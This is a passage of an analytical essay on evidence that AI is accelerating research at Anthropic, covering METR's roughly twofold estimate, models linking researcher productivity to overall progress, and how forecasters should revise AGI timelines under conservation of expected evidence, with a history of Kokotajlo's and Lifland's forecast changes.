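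The main public evidence on acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on how it analyses the index.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
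| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most other assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers has at least two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

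Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) But the scores of three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, make a lasting change in the rate more likely. A single jump worth six months of progress would bring AGI six months closer, while a lasting doubling of the rate would shorten a six-year wait to three years.

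### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by only 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't responsible. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they can't explain why it has lasted.

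Readers can't check this reasoning properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The 80% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that scores have risen faster.

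METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration because some growth rates have recently increased again, and because the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

### Double the progress, double the productivity?

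Doubling the rate of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and part of the progress comes from training on more chips.

Let u be the number of times more work AI lets each researcher do, and α the weight of labour compared with computing power in finding better algorithms. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress speeds up by u^α. When algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows fivefold, algorithms account for log 3 / log 15, or about 40%, of the growth in effective compute. The overall rate of progress then rises by a factor of

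0.6 + 0.4 × u^α

| Weight of labour, α | Overall speed-up if u = 2 | Overall speed-up if u = 12 | u needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 6 |

In this model, doubling everyone's productivity speeds up progress by only 10–25%, so if AI assistance has doubled progress at Anthropic, it must have far more than doubled researchers' productivity.

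In informal Slack polls, conducted by emoji vote, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this is twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the middle row of the table, a 12-fold gain corresponds to exactly the doubling METR found, but the match is no reason to believe either number, because nobody has measured α well and METR itself treats the polls as very loose evidence.

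People are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In a METR trial from spring 2025, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that AI made the developers 19% less productive, but they thought it had made them 20% more productive. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still overestimate the benefit. Their estimates also depend on what they are asked. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

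Output is easier to count than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) still infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming that each line is as good as before. A simple version of such a calculation gives code a weight of one third in research and holds all other work constant, so eight times the code yields 8^(1/3), or twice the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Even if he is right, the table implies that doubling researchers' output would have only a modest effect on overall progress.

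### Waiting for experiments

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try far more ideas. The benefit depends on whether the company has enough computing power to run all the experiments.

Suppose an experiment takes two days to code and three days to run. Coding it 12 times faster reduces the total from five days to about 3.2, so the whole experiment is 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.7 times as fast. The researcher could run several experiments at once, but each needs its own chips. If all the chips are already busy, the extra experiments have to wait.

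Better research taste avoids this limit. If choosing experiments better raises the share that produce something useful from one in ten to one in five, progress doubles with the same chips. AI that chooses experiments well would therefore matter more than AI that codes even faster. At Anthropic in October, AI helped mostly by assisting human researchers, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises the report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

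METR found no evidence that computing power for experiments, training compute, data or a lack of algorithmic improvements would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. This is weak evidence against the simple queueing argument. METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and it says it may be missing important ones.

Whether the feedback continues matters even more than the exact size of the current speed-up. Suppose AGI needs as much further progress as Anthropic would have made in six years at its old rate.

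| Rate of progress, compared with the old rate | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times, constant | 4.6 years |
| 2 times, constant | 3 years |
| 3 times, constant | 2 years |
| 2 times now, doubling every year | 1.6 years |

A one-off gain in productivity speeds up progress to a new steady rate. Progress keeps accelerating only if each generation of AI improves research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One year of faster-rising scores isn't enough to tell whether this will happen, especially since several other things changed at Anthropic during that year.

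### Anthropic's reply and its critics

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

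That is a serious argument for hiding the methods, but hiding them leaves the evidence for a very important claim with a company that has an interest in it. Anthropic's earlier public statements are a reason to want more disclosure. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than double. According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

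On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. According to the documentation for its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model probably hasn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the investor filing is partly a forecast, so it doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

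Critics also question METR's independence, because Anthropic decides what access it gets. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR takes no money from AI companies, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for this work. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. This criticism makes deliberate favouritism less likely, but it doesn't help anyone check the evidence.

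The strongest reason for doubt comes from OpenAI, which later in November published more detailed data than the public version of METR's report. On a similar measure, it found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, even though many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day and found it valuable. If heavy use of AI automatically doubled progress, OpenAI should have seen a larger effect. Anthropic may use AI better or have better internal models. Its earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would fit the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate most needs much more and better concrete evidence.

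Someone who thinks AGI needs new ideas can still treat AI's help as extra research effort. In the calculation based on failed attempts, doubling the effort in 2027 raises the number of trials from 7 to 14 and the chance of AGI that year from 1.9% to 3.7%. But this assumes the extra effort is spread over all kinds of research. If AI mostly helps people refine known methods on tasks with checkable answers, it adds fewer attempts at problems such as continual learning, and the chance rises by less.

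## When a coherent forecaster may revise in a predictable direction

Forecasters would have reason to change their dates if a second AI company doubled its pace of progress or somebody found a missing idea. But they can already imagine such news, and a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence limits how much they can expect it to change their forecasts. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of each.

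To derive the rule, let A be the arrival of AGI by the end of 2036, and let N be a piece of news that may come next year. AGI arrives either with N or without it, so

P(A) = P(N) × P(A | N) + P(not N) × P(A | not N)

P(A | N), the probability of A given N, is the probability the forecaster will assign to A if the news comes, and P(A | not N) is the one they will assign if it doesn't. The right-hand side is the expected value of tomorrow's probability. The same argument works for any number of possible news items, so the probability of AGI by a fixed date is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

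A forecaster who breaks the rule can expect to lose money. Suppose they give event A a 40% chance today but expect to give it 50%, on average, next year. Today they would sell, for $41, a ticket that pays $100 if A happens. Next year they would be willing to buy it back for $50 on average, at an expected loss of $9. They can avoid this loss by moving to 50% now.

The averages use the forecaster's own probabilities, so a badly mistaken forecaster can still obey the rule. The rule applies only while the event stays the same, so it doesn't cover a switch from full AGI to minimal AGI.

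### A year without AGI

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 10% a year from the end of 2026. The chance that AGI arrives within ten years is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1%

If 2027 passes without AGI, only nine years remain, and the chance by the same date falls to 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61.3%. The forecaster is already 90% sure of having to make this cut. Making it in advance would still be a mistake, because there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 2027 and the probability goes to 100%:

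0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61.3% = 65.1%

The possible rise is nine times as large as the fall and a ninth as likely.

The median date doesn't have this property. The median wait is the t for which 0.9ᵗ = 0.5, or 6.6 years, and with a constant hazard it stays at 6.6 years however long the forecaster has already waited. The median date therefore moves from mid-2033 to mid-2034 if 2027 passes without AGI, and a year later again for each further year. The chance of an early arrival doesn't cancel this drift. Even if the actual date replaces the median when AGI arrives in 2027, the average of the possible new medians is a quarter to a third of a year later than the old one. (The mean date is a martingale. If AGI always arrives at the end of a year, the mean wait is 10 years, and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.)

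Whatever the shape of the distribution, ruling out a year that has passed without AGI can move the median later but never earlier. If a forecaster's median keeps moving earlier, other evidence or a mistake must be responsible.

### A year without a stall

The passage of time can also raise the probability of AGI. Suppose another forecaster thinks AGI will arrive at the end of 2036 unless progress permanently stalls first, and puts the chance of a stall at 10% each year. With ten years to go, the probability of AGI is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%. Each year without a stall raises it, and a stall would reduce it to zero.

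| At the end of | AGI by 2036, if it could arrive in any year | AGI by 2036, if only a stall can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 2027 | 61.3% | 38.7% |
| 2028 | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| 2030 | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| 2033 | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| 2035 | 10.0% | 90.0% |

The first column assumes that AGI hasn't arrived, and the second assumes that progress hasn't stalled. Each forecaster has a 53% chance of revising in the same direction at least six times in a row. Someone reviewing the second forecaster's record in 2033 might well ask why the forecaster took so long to become convinced, even though every number in the record was right at the time.

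### Long runs in sound forecasts

Yudkowsky once complained that other people's beliefs move slowly in painfully predictable directions, and said a sane person's should follow a random walk. Gregory Lewis replies that a forecaster's possible future probabilities only have to average out to today's. A walk with equal steps up and down meets this condition, but so does a forecast that usually rises a little and occasionally falls a lot.

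Questions with a deadline often produce such runs, but Lewis finds them elsewhere too. In January 2022, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning the French presidential election. Suppose good news for Macron would raise that to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. The fall is twice the size of the rise, so the average stays at 60% only if good news is twice as likely as bad. That makes sense, because someone who expects Macron to win should also expect most of the news to favour him. Good news still justifies a small rise, because it wasn't certain.

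Lewis extends this to dates and other quantities with a long tail. New evidence usually moves the forecast towards the mode, but occasionally moves the forecast far out along the tail. AGI timelines usually have a long late tail, so new evidence can be more likely to move the median earlier than later.

For example, a forecaster might think it 70% likely that current methods are enough to reach AGI. Suppose they expect AGI to be equally likely at any time from 2028 through 2035 if current methods are enough, and at any time from 2040 through 2079 if they aren't. Their overall median is September 2033. If research during 2027 settles whether current methods are enough, there is a 70% chance that the median moves 1.7 years earlier, to the start of 2032, and a 30% chance that it moves 26 years later, to the start of 2060. If the evidence comes gradually, the median will most likely move earlier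 in a series of small steps.

This defence works only for forecasters who had given a large delay a substantial chance. It's worth asking them, before the next revision, how likely they think their median is to move much later.

People who forecast early dates may also take too much credit when others move towards them. Lewis imagines ten questions to which the consensus correctly assigns 90% and a rival assigns 99%. Nine of the ten events happen, and each time the consensus moves towards the rival. But the rival has a worse Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, at 0.196 against 0.180 for the consensus. This is because the one miss at 99% worsens the rival's score by more than the nine hits improve it.

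One reader of Lewis's argument still counts a run of revisions in the same direction as some evidence that forecasters react too slowly, since people often do and slow reactions make such runs more likely. The reader guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was twice as likely if its forecasters were slow, but admitted that the figure was made up. If the probability that they are slow started at 50%, that figure would raise it to about 67%, which is a reason to look more closely but far from proof.

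### How much a forecast should move

The rule also limits the total amount of movement, as Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* shows for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If a probability starts at p and eventually becomes 0 or 1, its final value has a variance of p(1 − p). Successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their expected squares also add up to p(1 − p).

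For a forecast that starts at 50%, the total is 0.25. A one-percentage-point change contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so a forecast that moves only in one-point steps takes 2,500 of them on average, or nearly five a week over ten years. A forecast that moves in ten-point steps takes 25 on average.

Commenters objected that evidence rarely comes in equal steps. In the constant-hazard example, 90% of the first year's expected squared movement comes from the one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives. A sound forecast can therefore change very little for years. Kwa and one of the commenters agreed that weekly one-point changes are reasonable under some assumptions and not under others, and that nobody should aim for them.

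Repeated swings are harder to defend than a steady trend. A forecaster at 20% can't give more than a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30%, because 2/3 × 30% is already 20%. By the same argument applied to the chance that AGI *doesn't* arrive, a forecaster at 30% can't give more than a 7/8 chance of returning to 20%. A single round trip is therefore unremarkable, since its probability can be as high as 58%, but the probability of ten round trips is at most 0.5%.

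### Being surprised by what one expected

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks many people revise predictably, and that some of them are wrong to do so. They become much more worried about an AI catastrophe when a company releases a better AI model, even though they had expected the improvement.

In 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical, he imagined someone who thinks it has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the future model feels unreal to them, so they guess only 20% for the case where it is scary smart and arrive at 18% overall. When the model turns out as they expected, they jump to 50%. On average, they will revise upwards by 24 points, which they could have predicted by asking themselves how they would react. The same thing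 can happen with AGI dates when people correctly predict a benchmark score by extrapolation and then shorten their timelines when they see it.

Carlsmith uses a limit that also follows from the martingale property: nobody should give more than a 1/x chance that their probability will ever rise x-fold. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should think their estimate has at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. He suspects he made this kind of mistake. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and soon more than doubled it. He had also given the necessary AI systems a 65% chance of existing by then, so his 5% implied only about an 8% risk if they did. When he pictured himself facing such systems, he realised he would be far more worried than that.

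But an imagined future reaction isn't always a good guide to what to believe now. Someone who is afraid of flying can predict that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self about AI because he will have more data by then.

He also accepts that some predictable increases are sound, and borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and 10% of such waterfalls are deadly, so the passengers' risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. But a missing sign can't justify a rise to 50%, because they already took that possibility into account in their original estimate.

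Carlsmith thinks that in most situations people should expect evidence to move them towards the truth, and so towards whatever they now think likely. A commenter on his essay points out that this often doesn't happen. If the waterfall is at the end of the river, each mile without it lowers the passengers' estimate and moves them away from the truth until the last moment. The same happens to the forecaster with the constant hazard if AGI arrives in 2036, since their estimate falls from 65.1% to 10% over the nine years before.

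Another comment mentions charts, discussed by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, that seem to show financial markets repeatedly revising their interest-rate forecasts in a predictable way. The commenter thinks rational learning about a slowly changing process can explain this pattern. Someone who can't tell whether a change will last should revise only part of the way at first, then further each time the change persists. Likewise, a forecaster who doubts that Anthropic's acceleration will last should move their forecast a little earlier with each new model that confirms it.

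Carlsmith adds that consistency with an old number is a poor reason to keep it. Many people state a probability without working out a distribution over what they might believe later, as is probably the case for many survey answers about AGI. If such a number turns out to be far too low, he recommends admitting the mistake and changing it.

### "Just update all the way"

Some people conclude from conservation of expected evidence that anyone who notices a trend in their own beliefs should jump straight to its end. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* objects with an example like the stall. Someone believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers solve the problem of controlling it, which they could do at any time. Each year without a solution makes catastrophe a little more likely, and a solution would make it much less likely.

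In the stall example, the forecaster's probability has risen four years running and stands at 53.1% at the end of 2030, a figure that already reflects any information in those rises. Staying at 53.1% gives an expected squared error of 0.531 × 0.469 = 0.25. Jumping to 100% gives 0.47, nearly twice as much.

According to the post, the advice does hold in a narrower case. Someone who doubts that AGI is near because of one specific obstacle should drop the doubt completely once a new system overcomes it, instead of retreating to a slightly weaker version. For instance, a forecaster who had said that AI couldn't do mathematics has little excuse for taking five years to withdraw the objection.

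A trend can also mean that the forecaster has already moved too far. A comment on the post describes someone who keeps hearing that other people have become convinced of a claim, without hearing why. Suppose a listener starts at 20% for AGI by 2030, and a single unpublished result justifies doubling the odds, which gives 33%. Five researchers announce one after another that they have changed their minds, all because of that result, and the listener doubles the odds each time. The probability goes from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. Extrapolating this trend would take the listener to nearly 100%, but the listener should go back to 33%.

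Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on reducing the risk from AGI, suspects that something like this has happened to AGI timelines. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he worries that many people defer to each other, including to each other's actions and moods. He also describes a "missing update". When a language model does something impressive, people rightly conclude that AI is more general than they thought, but they often fail to conclude that the task also needed less general intelligence than they thought.

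The effect of skipping it can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that current methods are close to AGI and a 70% chance that a certain kind of test requires general intelligence. Methods close to AGI will pass for certain, while other methods will pass only if the test doesn't require it. After a pass, the chance that the methods are close rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 45%

After the first pass, the probability that the test requires general intelligence should fall from 70% to 32%. A second pass on the same kind of test then adds no evidence, because any system that could pass the first could pass the second. But a forecaster who still uses 70% will raise their probability of AGI from 45% to 74% after the second pass, and raise it further with every similar result. Most of this long upward trend will come from counting the same discovery repeatedly.

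Benson-Tilsen makes the same point in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the researcher Abram Demski, who gave about even odds of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029. AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, but Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies assuming it will soon succeed at truly creative ones. Demski replies that companies have twice changed their methods when the old ones approached a limit, and that AI needs only the abilities that speed up AI research, since other abilities can catch up later. A commenter on *Views on when AGI comes* takes a middle position, that the missing update weakens the extrapolation from past successes but doesn't invalidate it. That seems right, because a success on a new kind of task is fresh evidence even if another success on an old kind isn't.

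Steady forecasts can be wrong too. In his original post, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance within 10 to 15 years and a median of around 2075. He later wrote that his views had changed little and that his median was definitely after 2035. Whether he has been right to keep his forecast nearly the same depends on what he expected to see. Other commenters pressed him to name things AI wouldn't soon do, and he found it frustrating to make his expectations precise. But he said he would think AGI was much closer if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often.

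A forecaster whose dates have moved a long way can check how much of the move each reason could explain. One commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* had moved their median from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035, and had at first put 30% on language models ceasing to improve. Ruling that out multiplies every other probability by at most 1/0.7, or 1.43. That alone could bring the median to 2032 only if the commenter already gave AGI at least a 35% chance by that year. The commenter had other reasons, including surprise at how easily a language model learned mathematics and a decision to stop relying on other people's forecasts.

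### What counts as a systematic error

A forecaster makes a systematic error if they could have predicted, from information they already had, that their revisions would average something other than zero. This definition applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date. For a median date, the error is a predictable departure from the drift that the forecaster's own distribution implies. Hassabis's remark that he is "updating nearer and nearer" would therefore reveal an error only if he could have predicted that his revisions toward earlier dates would be too large or too frequent to balance the chance of a setback.

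Sound forecasts look biased in hindsight. In the constant-hazard example, the probability of AGI by 2036 starts at 65.1%, then ends at 100% if AGI arrives by then and at zero if it doesn't. These final values average 65.1% only when both outcomes are included and weighted by their probabilities. If AGI arrives in 2028, nearly everyone who now has a later median will have had to move it earlier, including people who weighed today's evidence perfectly.

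The pattern Demski describes in his own timelines is closer to a real error. Over several years, his median for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. If he knows whom he will meet tomorrow and has heard their arguments before, he can predict the revision and should make most of it today. He had noticed the problem, and he defended his views against Benson-Tilsen partly to test them.

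It can be hard to establish what a forecaster knew. According to one comment on Carlsmith's essay, some people in about 2018–2021 based long timelines on OpenAI's claim that the computation used in training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single training run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, so the growth had to end by then, and AI would stagnate unless AGI came first. The true doubling time was probably six to ten months, and extra computation improved models more than early scaling laws had implied. Those people had to move to earlier dates when they learned this, but they had made a systematic error only if they already had good reason to doubt the figures. Someone who trusted the scaling laws in 2020, expected a model as capable as GPT-4 by 2023 and still cut years off their timeline when it appeared can't justify the revision by new evidence.

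## How forecasts have moved

For decades, people tended to expect human-level AI in about twenty years. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s and found that over a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. If a forecast always stays twenty years ahead, the predicted date moves a year later every year. But these predictions came from different people, so they don't show that any individual kept postponing the date.

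To tell whether forecasters change their minds, one has to compare the same person's forecasts of the same milestone over time. The AI Futures Project has made this easier by publishing a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI, with reasons for many of the changes. The table combines this history with the group's 2026 updates and other forecasts. Each row covers one forecaster and one milestone, and the dates are medians unless they are ranges.

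| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecasts, by the date they were made |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2020: early 2050s; 2022: 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | Human-level AI | 2018: about 2070; early 2020: about 2050 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI, in his own use of the word | August 2021: 2029; December 2022: 2027; February 2025: 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | April 2025: 2028; August 2025: end of 2029; January 2026: December 2030; April 2026: about mid-2029 |
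| Kokotajlo | AC | January 2026: late 2029; April 2026: mid-2028; August 2026: November 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | August 2026: end of 2028; November 2026: 2027 |
| Lifland | Transformative AI | 2021: 2060; July 2022: about 2050 |
| Lifland | AGI, in his own use of the word | January 2024: 2038; mid-2024: 2035; December 2024: 2032 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | April 2025: 2031; July 2025: 2033; January 2026: January 2035; April 2026: about mid-2033 |
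| Lifland | AC | January 2026: early 2032; April 2026: mid-2030; August 2026: January 2030 |
| Lifland | SAR | Before November 2026: about 2030; November 2026: 2027 |
| Hassabis | AGI | December 2025: 5–10 years away; October 2026: 2–3 years away |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | HLMI | 2016: 2061; 2022: 2060; 2023: 2047; December 2024: 2042 |

The forecasts in every row moved earlier overall, except in the rows that cover 2025, when Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved later. The rows aren't fully comparable, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts from August 2026 onward all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while its earlier forecasts were unclear about this.

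### From 2070 to 2027

The apparent 43-year fall in Kokotajlo's median between 2018 and the end of 2022 depends on early medians that he didn't state himself. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and by early 2020 he had raised this to 40%. The AI Futures Project later guessed that these probabilities corresponded to medians of about 2070 and 2050. A constant hazard rate would give medians of about 2061 and 2047, so the increase of ten percentage points could have moved his median 14 years earlier rather than 20.

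The forecast date moved another twenty years earlier during 2020, but the milestone also changed. In November, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. This is the point after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, and it needn't coincide with the arrival of human-level AI. He probably became more worried about early dates during 2020, but these figures don't show by how much.

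From 2021 he stated medians for AGI directly, and they moved much less. His median went from 2029 to 2027 by December 2022 and stayed at 2027 for more than two years. His wording still varied. In November 2023, for example, he forecast when 99% of fully remote jobs would be automated.

Lifland shortened his timeline more gradually. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. He gave less weight to earlier dates because he thought people who expected AI soon were more likely to go into AI or AI safety. In July 2022 he moved his median to about 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one of competition maths problems and the other of exam questions in many subjects.

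In 2022 his median moved ten years earlier, but his probability of AGI by 2036 rose only from a little over 10% to about 20%. The change in probability is a better measure of how much he changed his mind, because a probability for a fixed date shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, which implies a probability of about 50% or more by 2036, a much larger rise than in 2022.

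Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved his date from 2050 to 2038, but he suspects the cause was faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps further thought about Cotra's revision. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own date from the early 2050s to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten. Lifland attributes his move to 2035 at least partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. He chose 2032 in December 2024 because AI had scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and because early versions of the group's timelines model gave earlier dates than he expected.

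### The move to later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. They argued that high benchmark scores won't be enough to automate coding or research, because gaps will remain between benchmark tasks and real work, and closing them will take time. Kokotajlo suspected that he found this convincing because of recent events, such as a slowdown in the gains from pretraining. In August he moved to the end of 2029, after discussing timelines with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By November he was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", because AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

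Lifland's revisions had more to do with the group's own modelling. He moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the group's timelines model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, when he saw intermediate results from the model the group was about to publish.

The AI Futures Project attributes that model's later date for full coding automation largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. Lifland relied partly on the model, so he changed his mind, but more because the calculation had improved than because of news about AI.

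Malcolm Murray gives another reason why forecasts moved later in 2025. According to HotNews.ro, he says many people extended their timelines as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, and that a scenario like *AI 2027* would require many more practical skills for the messy real world. This fits Kokotajlo's reasons well, since the gaps argument rests on the same distinction between test results and real work. It explains much less of the change in Lifland's forecast.

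Kokotajlo's median would have moved somewhat later even without bad news, because time had passed without AGI arriving. This effect was probably small. Suppose that in April 2025 he gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving by January 2026 and about a 15% chance for each year around his median. When January came without AGI, his new median would have been the date by which he had previously given AGI a 52% chance. That is a shift of 0.02 / 0.15 = 0.13 years, or about seven weeks, whereas his median actually moved about two and a half years.

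### The reversal in early 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their AC and TED-AI dates earlier by about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project says that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. The two forecasters had shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

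The forecasters gave three reasons for the shorter doubling time: the newest models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, METR had released a new version of its measurements that showed faster growth than the old one, and they had analysed the existing data further. Only the first reason is news about new AI systems, while the other two changed the forecasters' understanding of progress that had already happened.

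Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A plain exponential calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. A three-hour horizon has to double about 11 times to reach three years, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Assumptions | Months until AC |
|---|---|
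| Three-year horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | 60 |
| One-year horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | 52 |
| Three-year horizon, doubling every 4 months | 44 |
| One-year horizon, doubling every 4 months | 38 |

The faster doubling brings the date forward by 16 months, and the lower requirement by about half that. Together they bring it forward by nearly two years in this calculation, more than Kokotajlo's median moved. His own model assumes that doublings get shorter over time, which reduces the effect of both changes.

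The group also checked its dates by comparing events with its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the transition from full coding automation to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Averaging individual predictions gives 75% instead, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average categories of prediction.

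In February 2026, progress looked slower than in the group's scenario, but in April it looked faster than the group had forecast. These findings are consistent because the scenario described Kokotajlo's most likely year, while the January medians were several years later. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace was therefore still faster than the medians implied.

The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to respected researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI research would soon be automated. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies thought an AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some researchers there do think so must count slightly in its favour. The group noted that many other researchers expect later dates.

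Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) records a similar change of mind. Its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on tasks with results that were easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's tasks. The ratio now seemed to be around 20, and possibly well over 100. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's. AI had turned out to be more useful at a given level of general ability than the author had thought, so the author also expected faster progress during 2026.

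According to the post, the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work didn't seem to be growing quickly, but Naam concludes from later company data that it grows every month. If he is right, forecasters who shortened their timelines because of METR's trend underestimated how long AI will take to become able to do a company's work. AI's success on easily checked tasks would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence about an AC.

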